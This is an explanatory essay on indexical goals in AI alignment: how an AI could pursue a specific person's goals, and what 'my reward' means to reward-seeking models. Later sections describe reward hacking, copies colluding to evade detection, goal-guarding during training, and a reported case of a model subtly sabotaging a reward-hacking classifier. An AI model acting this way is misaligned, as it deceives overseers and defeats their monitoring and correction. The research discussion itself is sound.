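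## Making one agent pursue another agent's indexical goal

An AI that looks after Alice has to serve her concern for herself, whether or not that concern would survive reflection. Suppose she wants to eat well. Her goal is a function U(w, c) over centred worlds, where *w* is a world and *c* is someone's position in it. U is 1 if the person at *c* eats well and 0 if not. The AI's position is different from Alice's, so its designers have to decide which position it should use for *c*.

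They could copy the goal unchanged, but then the AI would try to feed itself. This is a known mistake in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's goals from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot could learn from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee!"

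They could instead tie the goal to a description, such as "whoever gives me orders". The AI would then feed Alice while she is at the keyboard and Bob if he takes her place. It may also have a reason to decide who sits there. Suppose the AI can satisfy Alice, a fussy eater, with probability 0.8, and her neighbour, who will eat anything, with probability 0.99. Handing the keyboard to the neighbour would raise the AI's expected utility from 0.8 to 0.99.

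Or they could tie the goal to Alice herself:

V(w) = U(w, c_A(w))

where c_A(w) is Alice's position in the world *w*. V depends only on the world, so it is not indexical. Alice, Bob and the AI would all calculate the same number for the same world, and the AI can pursue V without being Alice.

Goetz objects to a cruder method, in which designers replace every self-reference in a person's values with a pointer to whatever it currently refers to. He thinks such a "shallow copy" would lose the reasons behind the values and make an AI inflexible. Suppose Alice cares about the safety of her street because she lives there. A shallow copy would replace "my street" with "Elm Street", and the AI would keep guarding Elm Street after she moved away. V avoids this mistake because it fixes only the person, and the rest of U still determines which street is hers in each world. But to construct V, the designers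 need the whole function U, including how Alice's concerns depend on her circumstances.

### Finding Alice and following her

To calculate V, the AI has to find Alice in every world it considers. If its world model consists of particles, or of variables no human has named, somebody has to specify which of them make up Alice. This is ontology identification, and it has to be solved in addition to the pointers problem of finding the things she values, because an AI with a perfect concept of food could still feed the wrong person.

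The dependence can also go the other way, because an AI must identify its programmers before it can ask them what they meant by "diamond". Each problem can still occur without the other.

Alice's position includes a time, so locating her once isn't enough. If c_A(w) marks only this evening, the AI has no reason to save food for tomorrow. To cover thirty years, V could add up U at Alice's position on each day, but the designers would then need a rule for who counts as Alice later. If an injury destroyed her memories and changed her tastes, they might want the AI to serve the person she had become or to respect what she had wanted before. If someone copied her, c_A(w) would mark two people, and V would be undefined until the designers specified how to combine U at the two positions.

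Some goals depend on what is in Alice's mind, such as her wish to live among things she finds beautiful. Suppose she would rate a landscape painting 8 and a bare grey wall 2, and a drug would make her rate the wall 10. If V uses her taste in the world the AI brings about, drugging her scores 10 and buying the painting scores 8. If V uses her current taste, the drugged world scores only 2, but the AI would keep buying landscapes after she tired of them. A better rule would allow the changes of taste that Alice would accept and rule out the others, but it would need a much more detailed model of her mind than a rule about food does.

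### A theory of relativity for meanings

Taylor compares the missing translation to the theory of relativity, which converts physical quantities between observers. Suppose a spaceship passes Earth at half the speed of light and fires a probe forward at half the speed of light, as measured on board. If *v* is the ship's speed, *u* is the probe's speed measured from the ship, and *c* here stands for the speed of light, the probe's speed measured from Earth is

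(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²) = (0.5c + 0.5c) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8c

The same rule works for a probe, a planet or a beam of light moving along that line. To convert the ship's measurements, an observer on Earth needs to know how the ship is moving, but nothing about its crew.

A "semantic theory of relativity" would do the same for what words and thoughts refer to. Converting "my stomach" from Alice's point of view to Bob's requires only knowing who is speaking. Converting "foreign" also requires knowing her nationality, "too spicy" her tolerance for chilli, and "beautiful" perhaps most of what is in her mind. Nobody has a general rule for determining which facts about a person a given term depends on and how to use them. Taylor thinks such a theory would be philosophically hard to work out.

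She refers readers to the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, whose books include *On the Origin of Objects* (1996) and *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smith holds that a mind "registers" something as an object of a certain kind, and that how it does so depends on its situation and what it is doing. He denies that the world comes already divided into objects that a mind only has to label. For example, the food Alice registers as leftovers might be bait to someone trying to catch mice. Alice also has to allow for her own movement to keep track of a dish, because a dish on her left is on her right once she turns round.

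If Smith is right, designers can't always translate Alice's objects into the AI's ontology first and deal with her point of view afterwards. They have to do both at once for "leftovers", because what counts as leftovers depends on whose meal it was and what they plan to do with the food. "Carbon" doesn't seem to depend on anyone's situation, so the two problems are probably easier to separate for some goals than for others.

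Taylor notes that such a theory would be less necessary for enhancing humans. An Alice with a better memory and sharper reasoning could pursue her own goals from her own position. The methods below are for cases where a different agent has to pursue them.

### Assistance games

An assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, has two players, a human and a robot, that act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). *s* is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the players' actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ and updates it by watching what the human does.

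Suppose the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that Alice wants soup tonight and a 30% chance that she wants fish. The right dish is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 2, and asking her subtracts 1 because it interrupts her. If the AI makes soup without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If it asks and she answers truthfully, the value is 10 − 1 = 9, so it should ask. It should stop asking once it is more than 87.5% sure, because acting on its best guess is then worth more than 9.

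The human also has a reason to teach. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot sees the choice and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52 and the person ignores the robot, they make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot might conclude that they strongly prefer paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. Making one of each is worth only 1 to the person, but a robot that understands the signal will then make 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would misread this person, because it assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them.

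The same paper proves that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its beliefs about θ. But the calculation is still very large, because a plan has to specify what the human would do for every possible θ. With three human actions and five values of θ, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) uses the fact that the human knows θ to remove this exponential growth. It also removes the need to assume that the human is perfectly rational. In the paper's larger games, the human still taught and the robot still interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

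Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger game in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a world based on Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan of the house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. Both players gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and both lose a point for each mistake.

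An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm was almost no help. Laidlaw and colleagues think this is because an untrained assistant places most blocks incorrectly, so it learns to build hardly anything. They also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, but warned that this might teach it to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

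Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search program uses those estimates to compare possible moves. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it with a simulated human based on recordings of five people, then tested it on new houses. They compared it with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper:

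| | House completed | Simulated human's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation-trained assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. If the assistant built the walls too high and the person removed a block, it could work out the right height and remove the other excess blocks.

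This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from someone's actions. But the experiment leaves out both difficulties in stating Alice's goal, because a house plan is the same from every position and both players' worlds consist of the same blocks. Training also compared the network's guesses with the true plans, but nobody has such a record of what Alice wants.

An assistance game doesn't specify how to find Alice either. It assumes that the human player's actions arrive through a known channel, so in practice the AI serves whoever uses that channel. If Bob uses Alice's keyboard, the AI will treat his choices as evidence of what she wants. The 2016 game also keeps θ fixed, so it doesn't address how to follow a person whose tastes change.

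### People as the source of labels

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski examines another way of pointing at what someone wants. His example is an AI that learns to build bridges from situations that people have labelled. To avoid the webcam problem, the designers could have it first learn a model of the world without labels, then learn which states of that model count as building a bridge. If the world model changed, the AI could learn the goal again from the same examples.

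But the labels are also events in the world. The AI could learn that a situation counts as "building a bridge" when it is one of the particular situations that people labelled as bridge-building for its training. This rule fits the data at least as well as the intended one, and better if the people made a mistake. More examples can't rule it out, because ruling it out would take an example that people labelled both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building.

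Demski suggests that people judge the AI's hypotheses as well as its examples. They could imagine a world where someone builds a bridge and nobody is there to label it. Unlike the faulty rule, the intended rule counts this as bridge-building. For Alice, the test case might be a good dinner that no trainer ever recorded. The method requires the AI to explain its model of the world in terms people can understand, which is a large problem in itself.

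An *approval-directed* agent takes the action that a person would approve of most, rather than planning to maximize approval over time. Demski says this removes some of the incentive to manipulate people. But the agent still has to learn a trustworthy model of the person's judgement and compete with systems that plan ahead. It also relies on its designers to make Alice's approval count and not Bob's.

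### Finding the user in a physical world

In the methods so far, someone connects the AI to a person through a keyboard or a set of labels. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy has tried to define the user mathematically, so that an AI could find the user in its model of the physical world.

The theory behind this starts from the fact that no observer has a special place in modern physics. As Kosoy and Appel point out in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a complete physical theory therefore doesn't specify which part of the universe an agent is. An ordinary learning agent needs extra "bridge rules" that locate its camera and define which physical events count as pixels. These rules can be more complicated than the laws of physics. An agent that starts without them would consider itself about as likely to be a clump of dust as a robot.

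Kosoy and Appel's agents instead have hypotheses that cover both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of computer programs. From these, they infer which programs the universe is running. Suppose a shop's till calculates 7 × 8. If the answer had been 54 instead of 56, the customer's receipt would have been different, so the universe runs that calculation. An agent can locate itself in the same way, by inferring which inputs the universe runs the agent's program on.

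*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* attaches value to computations rather than to physical states. For a diamond maximizer, the relevant computations are simulations of whatever physics its designers used to define diamonds. The agent can therefore keep the same goal under a new theory of physics, as long as it can tell whether the universe still carries out those computations. An odd consequence, called the monotonicity principle, is roughly that such an agent can't prefer that a computation not happen, whereas people often want bad experiences not to happen. In a later review of the paper, Kosoy called this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. A note in her *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) reports a "seemingly satisfactory" solution.

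Her alignment proposal, PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), uses this theory to look for the AI's *precursors*. An agent is a precursor if the AI would not have existed had that agent acted differently. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI lists its precursors. If any of them is something other than a human, an animal or an earlier AI, it discards the hypothesis, because a distant superintelligence is probably simulating the AI in that hypothesis. This is meant to deal with the kind of attack Christiano described for causal definitions of diamonds. The AI then follows a combination of the human precursors' utility functions.

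Kosoy suggests identifying the user as the precursor who can interact with the AI most quickly. Alice at the keyboard sees the AI's output and replies within seconds, while an engineer in another city takes longer. The person the AI should serve may still not be a precursor. If Alice's son sets up the AI for her without telling her, he could have prevented it from running, but she may not have been able to.

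PreDCA estimates what a person wants by comparing their behaviour with random behaviour. A utility function U is more probable if it is simple and if few random ways of behaving would do as well by it as the person does:

Pr(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy scores at least as well)

where K(U) is the number of bits it takes to describe U, and a policy is a complete rule for how to behave. Suppose "Alice eats well" takes 12 bits to describe and one random policy in 2²⁰, about a million, achieves it as well as Alice does. Its score is 2⁻¹² × 2²⁰ = 256. "Alice drops crumbs" takes only 6 bits, but one random policy in 16 does as well, so its score is 2⁻⁶ × 2⁴ = 0.25. The AI should consider the goal about eating 1,024 times as probable.

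A commenter on an overview of PreDCA worried that the best-scoring utility function might be "do exactly what Alice's brain would do". Suppose describing her brain takes 1,000 bits, and a random policy matches all her behaviour with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. This utility function would then score 2⁴⁰⁰⁰, far above the goal about eating. But the score depends on how the AI draws random policies. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers measures that make simple policies more likely. If the probability of matching Alice were then about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the utility function would score only 1.

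The AI uses the utility function the user had before the AI existed, so it can't raise its score by changing what Alice wants, as the drug did in the grey wall example. But if she later changes her mind for good reasons, the new preference counts only as far as her earlier values give it weight. Kosoy acknowledges a related weakness: once the AI is confident it has identified its users, it defers to them only as far as their utility function requires. She also had no concrete plan for classifying precursors reliably.

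Kosoy later renamed the approach Physicalist Superimitation and then Computational Superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still describes it informally. The AI receives a description of how a person behaves and pursues that person's goals more effectively than they do. One version applies the person's utility function to the AI's own actions and observations. Kosoy notes that an AI having the apparent experience of a person enjoying themselves is very different from that person having the experience. Copying Alice's goal unchanged causes the same problem. In another version, the AI maximizes the utility of what the person observes, so it could satisfy them with convincing illusions. She hopes that solving the problem of stating values in the right ontology would fix both versions.

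### Pointing at a file instead of a person

Tamsin Leake proposed an alternative to PreDCA because it seemed hard to predict whether PreDCA's mathematics would pick out the part of the user's mind that people would want it to. In her proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), a person receives a file containing a question and later saves a file containing an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer file would have contained if the first file had contained a different question, such as which future the AI should bring about.

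QACI therefore has to find the files in a physical description of the world, which *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* calls the "blob location problem". In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, a function divides the world into the question file and everything else, then replaces the file with a different question. Another division extracts the answer. Most ways of dividing the world give useless results, and the hope is that the ones that work are common enough to outweigh them.

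The file is probably an easier target than Alice, because the designers know every bit of it but can't write down exactly what makes something Alice. If it contains a million random bits, the same string is extremely unlikely to appear anywhere else by accident. It may still appear in a backup, and a sufficiently contrived way of reading the world could find it almost anywhere. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, believed they had filled in most of the critical details. The person's only role is to turn the question into an answer. If Alice answers "make sure I eat well", something still has to record that "I" means her.

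QACI's developers also present it as a way to implement *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky's proposal refers to humanity as a whole, so the AI doesn't have to single out Alice, but it does have to decide who belongs to humanity. Extrapolation might also leave indexical goals in place, since Lewis's gods show that knowing every fact doesn't remove them. Better-informed versions of Alice and Bob may each still want food for themselves.

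### Two people and the last meal

Suppose Alice and Bob are both hungry and there is one meal left. The AI has found both in its world model and correctly restated their goals as V_A and V_B. If Alice gets the whole meal, V_A is 1 and V_B is 0. If Bob gets it, the values are reversed. The goals conflict because they have the same form, as with the two mothers and the school place.

The AI could maximize a weighted sum of the two utility functions, but the two people's choices don't reveal the weights. As with the two farmers, multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten would leave his choices unchanged but make his dinner count ten times as much in the sum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups of people with competing objectives as a possible extension of their game. In the outline of PreDCA, Kosoy says only that the AI should "somehow" put the users' utility functions on a common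 scale before combining them.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes one source of weights. Imagine identical agents that choose a policy before they find out which role each of them will have. The best policy maximizes the sum of the roles' utilities, weighted by the probability of being in each role. Suppose half a meal is worth 0.6 to either person:

| | Alice eats it all | They share it | Bob eats it all |
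|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of being Alice | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 70% chance of being Alice | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

They share the meal if the agent is equally likely to be either person, but Alice gets all of it if the agent has a 70% chance of being her. Kosoy points out that no observation can reveal the right probabilities, so they have to come from the agent's prior, which amounts to a "notion of fairness". The AI's designer would have to choose that prior. Restating either person's goal more accurately would not help the designer choose, because both rows use the same V_A and V_B.

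## What "I" refers to in an AI's own goals

An AI that is supposed to serve Alice may acquire an indexical goal. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each attempt at a task and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, or reward. If the grader rewards plans that feed Alice well, the AI could learn to want Alice to eat well, or it could learn to want a high reward for itself. As long as the grader makes no mistakes, both goals lead to the same plans. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the second goal is plausible because it is simple and works for every task in training, although training is far from certain to produce such an AI.

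Both words in "my reward" need interpreting. The researcher Alex Meinke mentions several ways a model might think of reward, including what the grader wants, what will change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the number stored in a particular memory location. These differ if, for example, the AI can overwrite the stored number without satisfying the grader. Choosing among these meanings of "reward" is a question about ontology, while deciding what "my" refers to is a question about indexicality. AIXI has only one reward channel, so "my reward" is whatever comes through it. But a language model can run as thousands of copies at once, and it isn't obvious whose reward counts as "mine".

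### What each reading would lead an AI to do

Suppose a developer asks an AI to write a filter that catches *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward by cheating instead of doing the task properly. The AI will earn slightly more for a sound filter than for a subtly weak one. But a weak filter would let whichever AI it checks go on cheating and earn much more. An AI that wants "my reward" should therefore weaken the filter only if the filter will check something it counts as itself:

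| "My" covers | Filter checks this episode | Other copies | Copies playing another character | Its character on new weights | Another company's AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This episode | weak | sound | sound | sound | sound |
| Every copy of its weights | weak | weak | weak | sound | sound |
| A named character | weak | weak | sound | weak | sound |
| Any AI at all | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak |

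An AI that identifies with its weights cares about every copy of them, whatever character the copy is playing. If it identifies with a named character such as Claude, it doesn't care about copies playing someone else, but does care about the same character running on a new model.

Wanting reward for every copy of itself gives an AI a broad but still indexical goal. The copies all rank futures the same way, so they have no reason to compete with one another, but another company's AI with the same rule would want reward for its own copies. In terms of centred worlds, the utility stays the same when the centre moves between copies but can change when it moves to the other company's AI. The goal would be non-indexical only if the AI wanted reward for any AI at all.

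### Episodes, conversations and single actions

Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share reward with the current action, so an episode can be shorter or longer than a conversation. Suppose developers train an AI to do a job and then check its own work, with a separate reward for the check. The job and the check are two episodes, even in one conversation. An AI that wants reward for the current episode will report its mistakes during the check if honest reports earn more reward, but one that wants reward for the whole conversation may hide them if a report would lower its score for the job. Many conversations can also form a single episode if their combined result earns one reward.

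The self could be even smaller than an episode. Basic reinforcement learning strengthens each action in proportion to its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

G_t = r_t + γ × r_(t+1) + γ² × r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step *t*, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards, at most 1. Developers usually give language models a single reward at the end of an episode. If they don't discount it, every action has the same return, so an AI that seeks the return on its current action behaves just like one that seeks reward for the episode.

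The two can differ if a supervisor also scores actions separately. Suppose the final reward is 6, but a cautious first action would lower it to 5. The supervisor adds 2 to that action's return for being cautious. The first action's return then rises from 6 to 7, while the return of every later action falls from 6 to 5. An AI that cares only about the return on its current action will be cautious, even though this lowers the return of its later actions. Redwood Research suggests that such an AI might be safer, since it would be nearly impossible to take over the world with one action.

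An AI whose "I" covers only the current episode might still make long plans, because it might regard its whole deployment as one episode. Seizing power could then be a good way to get reward within it. An AI can also have long-term goals without a broader sense of "I". *Two concepts of an episode* describes a company that rewards a model in the short term for actions that seem likely to maximize long-term profit. The model might come to want the long-term profit. That goal extends beyond the episode, because it concerns results too late to affect training directly, but it doesn't refer to the AI or its copies.

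### How training could widen or narrow the self

An *on-episode reward seeker* pursues reward only for the current episode, while a *beyond-episode reward seeker* pursues it for some larger self, such as every copy that shares its weights. Beyond-episode seekers are probably more dangerous because copies in different episodes would have a reason to cooperate against their developers and avoid detection.

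Before reinforcement learning begins, an AI may already lean towards the broad reading. It has learned from text that usually refers to a model by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual. Developers may also have trained it to have a consistent character, which every copy shares. If such an AI then learns to seek reward, it may seek it for everything that has its name.

Training can push against this when episodes affect each other. Suppose an AI has cheated on a task, and in a separate episode developers ask it to confess. An honest confession earns a reward of 1, and a cover-up earns 0.7 on average. After a confession, the developers also close the loophole, which lowers the reward in ten later episodes by 0.1 each. An on-episode seeker confesses, because 1 is more than 0.7. A seeker that counts all ten later episodes covers up, because it loses 0.3 now but keeps 1 later.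 But the extra reward in later episodes strengthens only the actions taken in those episodes, not the cover-up, so training makes confession more likely.

Under this pressure, the AI's goal might shrink to the current episode, or the AI might keep its broad goal and confess anyway so that training has nothing to correct. Both responses look the same in training. The second, called *goal-guarding*, requires the AI to understand how training would change it and to plan around that.

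Shrinking the goal may take only a small change to the weights, because the AI can keep pursuing reward and only has to change what it counts as "my" reward. Goal-guarding is also harder for a beyond-episode reward seeker than for an AI with a hidden goal of making paperclips. The paperclip maker has almost no chance to act on its goal during training, but a reward seeker can cover for another copy at any time, and each time it does, training can weaken its goal.

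Selection by developers, however, works against AIs whose goals cover only the current episode. Such an AI gains nothing from being released, so it may misbehave openly in a test, whereas an AI that guards its goals tries to pass. The narrow goal might also widen again after release if copies of the AI pass notes to one another.

A 2026 analysis of these pressures gave tentative credences, based on judgement, for reward-seeking AI systems in the near future: 55% for on-episode seekers, 25% for beyond-episode seekers that guard their goal, and 20% for beyond-episode seekers that don't. It favoured the narrow self mainly because near-future models probably won't be very good at goal-guarding, their idea of themselves is easy to change, and training will probably involve some interaction between episodes. The credences assume that an AI seeks reward, so they don't imply that 55% of future systems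 will be on-episode reward seekers.

### Meinke's objections

Meinke doubts two common reasons for expecting the narrow reading. The first is that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, gives the model a goal about its own current run. He thinks the same arguments could favour goals about something in the real world. This fits the argument from names, since text about AI rarely discusses a single training run as an individual.

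The second reason is that training several AIs together forces each to look after itself. Meinke finds this fairly plausible but thinks another kind of training has the opposite effect. An AI with a long task may delegate parts of it to copies of itself, called sub-agents. It may also fill its context window (the text a model can take in at once) and have to continue from a summary in a new one. In either case, it does better if it identifies with the other instances. He expects that developers currently do far more of this kind of training than training in which copies compete.

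How far this widens the self depends on how developers assign reward. Suppose a sub-agent can give up 1 point on its own part of a program to gain another sub-agent 2 points. If both parts count towards one reward, helping raises that reward by 1. Under Redwood Research's definition, the two sub-agents are in the same episode, so even an on-episode seeker will help. If each sub-agent is rewarded only for its own part, helping lowers its reward by 1, so training discourages helping.

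Meinke's kind of training therefore rewards copies for cooperating, whatever their reason for doing so. An AI could learn a narrow goal of helping whoever shares its reward, or a broad sense of self that leads it to help any copy of itself. The broad self is a natural generalization from years of work with sub-agents, but the training data fits the narrow goal equally well. Scoring each sub-agent separately on coding projects would favour the narrow goal, and developers have a reason to do this, because individual scores give clearer feedback on particular actions.

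### The model that weakened a classifier

The best-known evidence of a broad self comes from a 2025 Anthropic study. Researchers produced a model that had learned to reward hack in environments from the company's real training. In one transcript, someone asked the model to write instructions for a classifier that would detect reward hacking and other worrying reasoning. The model reasoned about how to subtly weaken the classifier and wrote faulty instructions.

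The classifier wasn't going to check the episode the model was in. A model that sought reward only in the current episode would have had no reason to weaken the classifier, unless it expected a higher score for bad work. Meinke regards the case as mild evidence that the model valued reward at least partly non-indexically, because it wanted future instances of itself to get reward easily. By the definition used here, a goal about "future instances of *itself*" is broad but still indexical. We can't tell from the transcript whether the model would have done the same for another company's AI.

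Researchers built this model to reward hack, so its behavior is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such goals. A simpler explanation might be that the model learned to act like a character who cheats and dislikes people who investigate cheating. Such a character would sabotage the classifier without considering how much reward any copy would gain.

### Whether the goal belongs to a character

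This second explanation fits the account of AI assistants in Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate the many people and fictional characters who appear in its data. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. On this account, one can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond that way.

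The account explains some otherwise strange results. Researchers trained models to put security holes in code, and the models began to say in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Someone who sabotages code unprompted is probably malicious, but someone who writes insecure code on request may only be following instructions. In one of these misaligned models, researchers found a feature that strongly controlled the bad behaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text.

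If the Assistant holds the goals, then "I" means whatever that character would mean by it. That meaning can be odd because the character is built partly from human examples. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When an AI speaks of "my body" in this way, its "I" refers to nothing.

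Marks and colleagues don't know whether the Assistant is the only source of goals. The network might have goals of its own and play the Assistant only to achieve them, or it might be more like a simulator with no goals. In an intermediate case, training for user engagement teaches the network to switch between characters until one of them holds the user's attention. The system then pursues engagement although no character has that goal, so asking what the Assistant means by "I" would not reveal it.

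Marks and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows goals in text outside the Assistant's own speech. They wrote a message from a user who was about to toss a coin. On heads, the user would ask the Assistant a harmless probability question, and on tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. They stopped just before the result and let the model continue the *user's* message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the same model before post-training mostly gave each side about 50%.

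The Assistant's preferences had affected someone else's words. The network may share those preferences, or it may have learned to write stories in which things go the Assistant's way. Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this are much evidence for one view over another. They also report that, outside the format of a conversation, trained models usually continue text much as they did before post-training, which counts against the idea that the network constantly pursues its own ends.

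Anthropic's *Persona selection model* expresses confidence that its account describes an important part of how today's assistants behave, but less confidence that the account is complete or will stay accurate as post-training gets longer. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the account is already incomplete and that relying on it for superintelligence is probably risky. Marks and colleagues saw no obvious decline in its usefulness during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they base this on intuition, not measurement.

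Even if the goals belong to a character, what "I" refers to depends on how many of that character there are. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes two ways to count. On the *instance-persona* view, each stretch of a conversation in which a model keeps up one persona is a candidate for a separate mind. On the *model-persona* view, stretches from different conversations belong together if the same model keeps up the same persona in them. "My reward" would cover one stretch on the first view and perhaps millions on the second. Both views require personas to have fairly sharp and stable boundaries. The paper objects that finding a direction in a network's activity that controls a trait such as sycophancy doesn't show where one AI mind ends and another begins.

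### What models say when asked who they are

*Models differ in identity propensities*, a companion to a 2026 paper on identity in AIs, describes tests in which a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the model) told each model what it was. The model then had to give its reasons before rating how it would feel about switching to other identities.

The first test covered 15 models and used a scale from −2 to +2. On average, identifying with the weights scored +0.59 and identifying with a character scored +0.58. A reworded version of the weights prompt scored +0.58, so the models seem to have responded more to its meaning than its wording. A prompt that made the model part of a research collaboration scored −0.81, and a self-contradictory one scored −1.72.

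The second test gave 13 models a choice of six identities: the current conversation, the weights, all copies running at the same time, the model family across versions, the character, and the model together with its tools and memory. When the models started with only their name and the words "an AI assistant", 11 of the 13 favoured the character. But models that had been assigned one of the six identities usually preferred to keep it, making it their first choice in 75% to 96% of trials on average, depending on the identity.

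These results suggest that a paragraph of instructions can change what a model calls "I". Developers might be able to use such instructions to encourage a narrow self, though users could also write prompts that encourage a broad one. But the evidence about goals is indirect, because the models were rating descriptions in a single reply and developers train them in how to talk about themselves. A model that says it is only the current conversation might still protect its copies when reward is at stake.

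A later experiment, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, complicates the finding that models prefer coherent identities. It repeated the second test with self-contradictory versions of the six prompts, offered in various mixtures with the originals. As its title indicates, models can also keep an identity that contradicts itself. A stable answer to "Who are you?" is therefore poor evidence that a model has a consistent idea of itself, let alone one that guides its choices.

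### Experiments that could tell the readings apart

Researchers could turn the filter example into an experiment by asking a model for the same filter many times, changing only which AI the filter will check, and comparing the quality of the results. A model that weakens filters for its copies but not for its successors would fit the row for weights, while one that protects AIs with its character even on new weights would fit the row for character. The model would have to believe what it was told about the filter's use, and researchers would need to rule out a general dislike of such filters. To do that, they could ask it to repair a filter that wrongly penalizes honest copies. A model that seeks reward for its copies should do that job well, but one whose character leads it to sabotage research on cheating might do it badly.

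Redwood Research discusses *honest tests*, in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its training inside a sealed environment. An on-episode seeker should set its reward to the maximum, since it doesn't care whether developers then decide not to release it. A beyond-episode seeker has a reason to hold back, but so does an AI that doesn't want reward, so good behaviour in this test doesn't distinguish the two. The AI may also suspect a trick, and training it to behave well in honest tests may teach it not to believe the offer.

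Another test is to have a model monitor a copy of itself, with a separate reward for catching misbehaviour. An on-episode seeker should report the copy if it expects developers to recognize the misbehaviour and reward the report. A model that counts the copy's reward as its own may stay silent. An *influence seeker*, which will give up reward to keep affecting how the AI behaves after release, may also stay silent, because a report could lead developers to withdraw both copies.

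Meinke's objection suggests a test with sub-agents. Researchers could train a model on projects where all the sub-agents share one reward, then tell it that each will be rewarded separately and offer it a choice between 1 point for itself and 2 for another copy. If it takes the point, it had probably been cooperating for the shared reward. If it chooses the 2 points for the copy, they could repeat the offer with a different company's model as the recipient to see whether it was helping a copy of itself or would help anyone.

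## Whether the AI has to be a long-horizon consequentialist

Alice's goal is hard to state for an AI that will plan thirty years of meals around it. If a less ambitious AI could feed her just as well, its designers might not have to state the goal at all. Taylor argues that less ambitious AIs won't be enough for some purposes, though she is much more confident in some steps of her argument than in others.

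### Taylor's argument

Taylor first argues, with fair confidence, that planning by consequences helps an agent solve hard problems. Some problems, such as multiplying large numbers, don't need it. But people judge many solutions by their results. A plumber, for example, has fixed a sink only if the sink works. Planning also helps with abstract problems. A mathematician looking for a proof of Fermat's last theorem has to predict which lines of thought will help, even though nobody judges the proof by its effects on the world. Taylor adds that long-term planning helps with problems that have long time horizons, just as short-term planning helps with short ones.

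She is less confident that an AI built for abstract problems will come to model the real world. She expects it because people choose the problems, and an AI can often find the right answer more easily if it works out where a problem came from. The best caption for a photograph, for example, depends on who wrote the captions used to mark the AI's answers. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who asked for it, but an AI mathematician has limited capacity, so it still benefits from knowing which problems it is likely to get.

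Taylor next argues that an AI that models the world may come to care about it, a step she calls somewhat speculative. If people bred animals to solve problems, the animals would also want other things. Similarly, an AI mathematician might come to value an abstract quality, such as elegance, and pursue it outside mathematics. It would probably solve problems less well than an AI that cared only about solving them. But it might also be simpler, which could make it easier to find through training.

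The argument is less speculative when people want a long-term result, such as space exploration. Taylor expects a sufficiently capable AI given such a task to cause large harms by default. For example, a factory that made nearly as many paperclips as possible over a long period would destroy the places where people live.

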